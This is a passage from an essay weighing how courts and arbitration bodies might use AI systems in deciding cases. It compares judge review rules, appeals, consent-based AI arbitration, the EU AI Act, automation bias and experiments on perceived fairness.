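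Many of them would otherwise get no advice. Owens and colleagues cite an estimate that low-income Americans get little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. A chatbot can be useful to someone in that position even if it is less accurate than a lawyer, as long as it is better than guessing.

### Making the judge read it, or answer it

A court rule could require every judge to read the system's answer before she gives judgment. She would keep all her authority, but she would have to find out whether the system disagreed with her. She should write down a provisional answer first, so that agreement between them still counts as evidence. If she skimmed the system's answer and never changed her mind, the rule would fail, and the court would still get 800 questions right.

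A stricter rule would let the judge depart from the system's answer only if she gave her reasons in the judgment. American federal judges follow a similar rule in sentencing. The sentencing guidelines have been advisory since 2005, but a judge must still calculate the recommended range and explain any sentence outside it.

Such a duty would give the tenant something to appeal against. If the judge wrote that the system had overlooked a clause in the lease, a higher court could check whether it had. But the duty would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. A judge with 40 cases waiting might accept an answer she correctly believes is wrong. Requiring reasons whether she agrees or not would remove that incentive, but it would use up some of the time the system saves.

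The duty should not apply in the same way to open questions. If the law permits two answers, a judge who chooses differently from the system has not departed from the law. She should only have to explain why the question is open and why she chose as she did.

### Sending disagreements to a higher court

Under an automatic appeal, the judge's ruling stands if the system reaches the same result. If the results differ, the case goes to an appeal court, which makes the final decision.

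Suppose the appeal court is no more accurate than the judge and makes independent errors. It hears the 190 cases in which only the system was right and decides 152 of them correctly. It also hears the 40 in which only the judge was right and decides 32 correctly. Adding the 760 cases that both got right gives 944 correct decisions. That is almost as many as the 950 from obeying the system, and human judges still make every decision.

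Three things could reduce this benefit. The appeal judges may share the first judge's mistakes, and if they shared all of them, the total would fall back to 800. The court would have to hear 230 extra appeals for every 1,000 cases. Many disagreements would also be over open questions, where the appeal court would only replace one permissible answer with another.

The arrangement also puts pressure on judges to agree with the system, because their rulings are automatically reviewed only when they differ from its answers. If all the judges avoided review by following the system, the court would get 950 questions right, but the system would in effect decide every case.

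### Letting the system decide first

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal writer Lat proposed testing AI judges in minor cases. With the parties' consent, a "judge-bot" would make the first decision, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. Lat was due in traffic court to contest a ticket at the time, and he would have accepted this arrangement for his own case if it had meant an immediate ruling.

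Letting people appeal to a human judge as a safeguard can make a more accurate system less accurate. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. If one in five losers appeals, regardless of merit, the judge hears 190 correct decisions and 10 mistakes. She corrects eight of the mistakes but overturns 38 of the correct decisions, which leaves 920 correct decisions in total.

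A judge who is right 80% of the time improves the result only if more than 20% of the decisions appealed to her are wrong. This could happen if people mostly appealed when they had found a real mistake. Courts could encourage that by requiring the loser to identify a mistake, such as a missing clause or a repealed statute, but many litigants could not do this without a lawyer.

If the judge decides every case afresh, she gets 800 right and makes no use of the system. She would get 950 right by signing whatever it produces, but her review would then add nothing. She is most useful when she concentrates on what she can check better than the system can, especially whether the file describes the tenant's case correctly.

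The number of courts that have gone this far is unclear. Datzov (2024) writes in *AI Jurisprudence* that many courts around the world have adopted automated adjudicators or judicial "employees". But some reports of machine judges have been wrong. In 2019 the press reported that Estonia was building a robot judge for small claims, but the country's justice ministry denied this in 2022.

### Arbitration by consent

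In arbitration, the parties can give the system power by agreement, so no legislature needs to. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

Despite the name, the AI has no binding authority. Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, explains the procedure:

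1. The parties submit their arguments and documents.
2. The AI writes a summary of the case, and both parties check it.
3. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments, then has the AI draft a legal analysis and an award.
4. The human arbitrator revises the draft, issues the award and takes responsibility for it.

Having the parties check the summary is sensible because they are likely to notice a missing fact. The association claims the process takes at least 20–25% less time than ordinary arbitration on documents and costs 35–45% less. These figures do not show whether the awards are more accurate.

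The AI Arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). One reason was that both parties have to agree to use it. Once a dispute has begun, a party who expects to benefit from a human mistake has no reason to accept a more accurate arbitrator. The association planned to extend the service to other kinds of case later in 2026.

Fortuna Arbitration has gone further with Arbitrus, an arbitration system it describes as fully automated. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, say it can settle a dispute for $10,000 that would otherwise cost $100,000. They tested it on 100 hypothetical cases and found no invented material and only two ungrounded sources, but these checks do not show that the rulings were correct. As the title indicates, they also have an interest in the result, because they built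 the system and want people to buy it.

Gandall and colleagues rely on the US Federal Arbitration Act, under which courts must enforce arbitration agreements and follow the parties' method of choosing an arbitrator. Other countries are stricter. French law on domestic arbitration, for example, requires an arbitrator to be a natural person.

In one Quebec arbitration, the parties had not agreed to have a machine decide their dispute. A care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. Its contract required notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came nearly three years late, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports that he had relied on cases and commentary that an AI tool had made up. The Quebec Superior Court annulled his award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award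 for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

The arbitrator's answer may well have been correct. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* says the court found the 90-day deadline valid and added that an error of law would not have been a reason to annul the award anyway. The court annulled it because the parties had chosen this arbitrator to decide, and he had in effect passed the decision to a machine. If he had decided the case himself, the award could have stood even if he had got the law wrong.

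The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. It might have upheld the award if the arbitrator had checked the sources, or if the invented sources had been a minor part of his reasoning. In the United States, *LaPaglia v. Valve* raised a similar question about AI-assisted drafting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

Consent is also less meaningful when one side writes the contract. A landlord could require in every lease that disputes go to a system he chooses, and a tenant who needs somewhere to live would probably sign. The clause may help her if the system is more accurate, but she has no way to know whether it is, and the landlord has a reason to choose one that favours landlords.

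### What European law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) allows courts to use AI under certain conditions. It classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The category also covers systems used in a similar way in arbitration and other procedures whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. It does not cover purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

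Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and meet an appropriate standard of accuracy. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and disregard or reverse their output. Overseers should know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

The Act's preamble says that AI can support judges but must not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision. A preamble guides how courts read a law but does not itself create duties, and the Act does not list automated judging among its prohibited practices. But the Act makes no exception for accuracy, so a system that made fewer mistakes than any judge in Europe would still be high-risk, and a judge would still have to be able to overrule it.

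These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply to AI systems for courts from 2 December 2027, because the Act lists the administration of justice among its high-risk uses.

It is less clear how the rules affect a judge who asks an ordinary chatbot what a word means. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and the chatbot's maker may not have intended it for judges. This use may therefore be the hardest to regulate, and it is also the hardest for the parties to detect.

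### How advice becomes the decision

A judge can have the final say and still always defer to the system. She can blame the system if she follows it and it is wrong, but she alone is responsible if she wrongly overrules it. Overruling also takes time, and it becomes less rewarding as the system improves. A judge who checks ten answers a day from a system that is 99.9% accurate will find a mistake about once every 100 working days, and she may stop checking long before she finds one.

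The first answer a person sees can also influence her own. Nielsen and colleagues cite a sentencing experiment in which an arbitrary number affected participants, including judges, at least as much as precedent did. A number from a respected system could easily have a stronger effect.

Judges in Shenzhen, China, used AI differently. They chose the outcome first and then asked a language model to justify it, according to an ethnographic study by Liu and Li (2024) that Nielsen and colleagues describe. The model justified whatever outcome they gave it, so it neither decided the cases nor corrected the judges. Liu and Li warn that judges can easily overlook errors in reasoning that supports what they already believe. A system can improve accuracy only if it answers the legal question before anyone tells it which answer to defend.

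There is also evidence that judges pay too little attention to machines. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on software that advises judges about bail and sentencing and found that it had a modest effect or none on their decisions. Another study, cited by Nielsen and colleagues, found that only about 10% of judges predicted reoffending better than the software. If so, most of the others would have made better predictions by following it.

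These findings may be consistent. A judge can ignore a risk score without any extra work, but if she sets aside a complete draft, she has to write her own. Drafts also look finished, which may be why the Quebec arbitrator did not check whether his sources existed. Evidence about risk scores may therefore understate how much judges will rely on systems that write judgments.

Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will be most tempted to consult AI in difficult cases, as Newsom did. That would be unfortunate, since those cases are more likely to involve open questions. They recommend software that shows several answers side by side and records them, to make uncritical reliance less likely. A judge who saw 12 answers for the tenant and eight for the landlord would be less likely to treat either answer as settled.

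Judges who follow a more accurate system will make fewer mistakes, but the system may gain power over their rulings without anyone having decided to grant it. A legislature that votes to let the system decide lease disputes can set limits, require public testing and repeal the law. If judges just stop disagreeing with the system, it has the same influence without any of those controls.

### Experiments on whether people think it is fair

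Much of the research on whether people would accept AI judges concerns perceived fairness. In 2022 Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, published two experiments on it. In the first, participants read about a man called John Smith who had lost one of three cases:

- an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera with an alleged smudge on its lens
- a court denied him bail on a drugs charge
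- a court gave him the maximum of 15 years for manslaughter

The experimenters used eight versions of each case, varying whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision-maker reached the result. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. When the algorithm held a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

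Participants rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human judge's, a difference that Chen and colleagues call the "human-AI fairness gap". A hearing and an understandable decision made the gap smaller. In some circumstances, people saw a case decided by the algorithm as no less fair than one decided by a human judge. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that it had not let John speak or had not understood him.

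That last result is some evidence against critics' claim that people want above all to be heard by another person. If people mistrust machine judges mainly because they expect them to make more mistakes, good evidence of accuracy should reduce the mistrust. But participants had already read that the algorithm was very competent, so telling people that a machine is accurate may not be enough.

Avery tested whether people respect a ruling less if they know AI wrote it. Participants read a court's opinion about a statute on the use of a public park. The text was always the same, but in one version the court worked alone, in another it used AI for research, and in a third AI did the research and wrote the opinion, which the court merely approved.

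When AI had written the opinion, participants thought it had significantly less moral authority, was less able to influence people's moral beliefs, and was a weaker sign of what society considers acceptable. The effect was smaller when AI had only done the research. Avery found a similar pattern with legislation. Because the wording never changed, the quality of the opinion's reasoning cannot explain his results.

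**Adding a human reviewer.** More recent experiments were more encouraging for mixed arrangements. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, in which a total of 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The review could be thorough or brief, according to NJB's seminar notice, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

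Adding even a minimal human review eliminated the fairness gap among white participants and among conservatives, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn that this could allow "human-washing," in which a court gets people to accept a flawed algorithm by having someone glance at its decisions.

This seems to conflict with Avery's finding that even using AI for research made a ruling less respected, but the studies measured different things. People may think that a judge who consults AI has treated the parties fairly and still feel less moral respect for her ruling. The results may also differ because Avery compared versions of a written opinion, while the other experiments compared procedures.

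In a 2018 Pew survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 56% of Americans thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions and 42% thought it acceptable. The same review describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority group did. That could help explain the partial effect among Black liberals in the 2026 experiments, because adding a human judge is less reassuring to people who have reason to distrust human judges.

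Outside the courts, people sometimes choose the machine. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistribution, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human to make the decisions. Yet they rated the humans' decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness. People's preferences beforehand can therefore differ from their judgements once they know whether they have gained or lost.

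It is uncertain whether people will become more accepting as they get used to AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. But people who trust AI are also more likely to use it, and the association sells an AI service. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, found no significant effect from personal use of AI tools or from how much people thought they knew about AI.

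### What a fairness gap can and cannot show

A gap in perceived fairness is a practical problem for a court. As Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point out, people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair. If tenants and landlords refused to accept a machine's rulings, bailiffs would have to enforce more of them, and some of the benefit of more accurate decisions would be lost.

But perceived legitimacy is only a belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide, and that belief can be mistaken. A century ago, many people might have rated a woman judge as less fair than a man who gave the same ruling. Their ratings would have been a reason to expect trouble in her courtroom, but they wouldn't have been evidence that she lacked authority.

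People's reasons for disliking machine judges matter more than the size of the gap. If they think the machine makes more mistakes than it does, better information might change their minds. If they object because nobody would be accountable for the ruling, greater accuracy does not address that objection, and some philosophers would agree with it. Experimenters who collect only fairness scores cannot tell which reason people have.

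A small gap is just as poor a guide. In the 2026 experiments, a brief human review made people as satisfied as a thorough one. A reviewer who barely reads the file corrects few mistakes and can hardly take responsibility for the ruling. The procedure then looks fair but gains little of what human judgment is supposed to add.

The experiments also provide little evidence about questions of law. In the first one, the camera case depended on whether there was a smudge, which is a question of fact. The bail decision required predicting what John would do, and the sentencing decision required weighing his crime against his circumstances. The law left the judge a choice in sentencing, so there may have been no single correct answer for a machine to find. People might feel differently about a machine that only decides whether an email counts as "in writing".

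John's case also didn't make participants choose between accuracy and a human judge, since both decision-makers were supposed to be highly competent. A closer test would tell participants that the judge gets 200 of every 1,000 cases wrong and the system 50. They would then choose which should decide a rent dispute, without yet knowing whether they were the landlord or the tenant.
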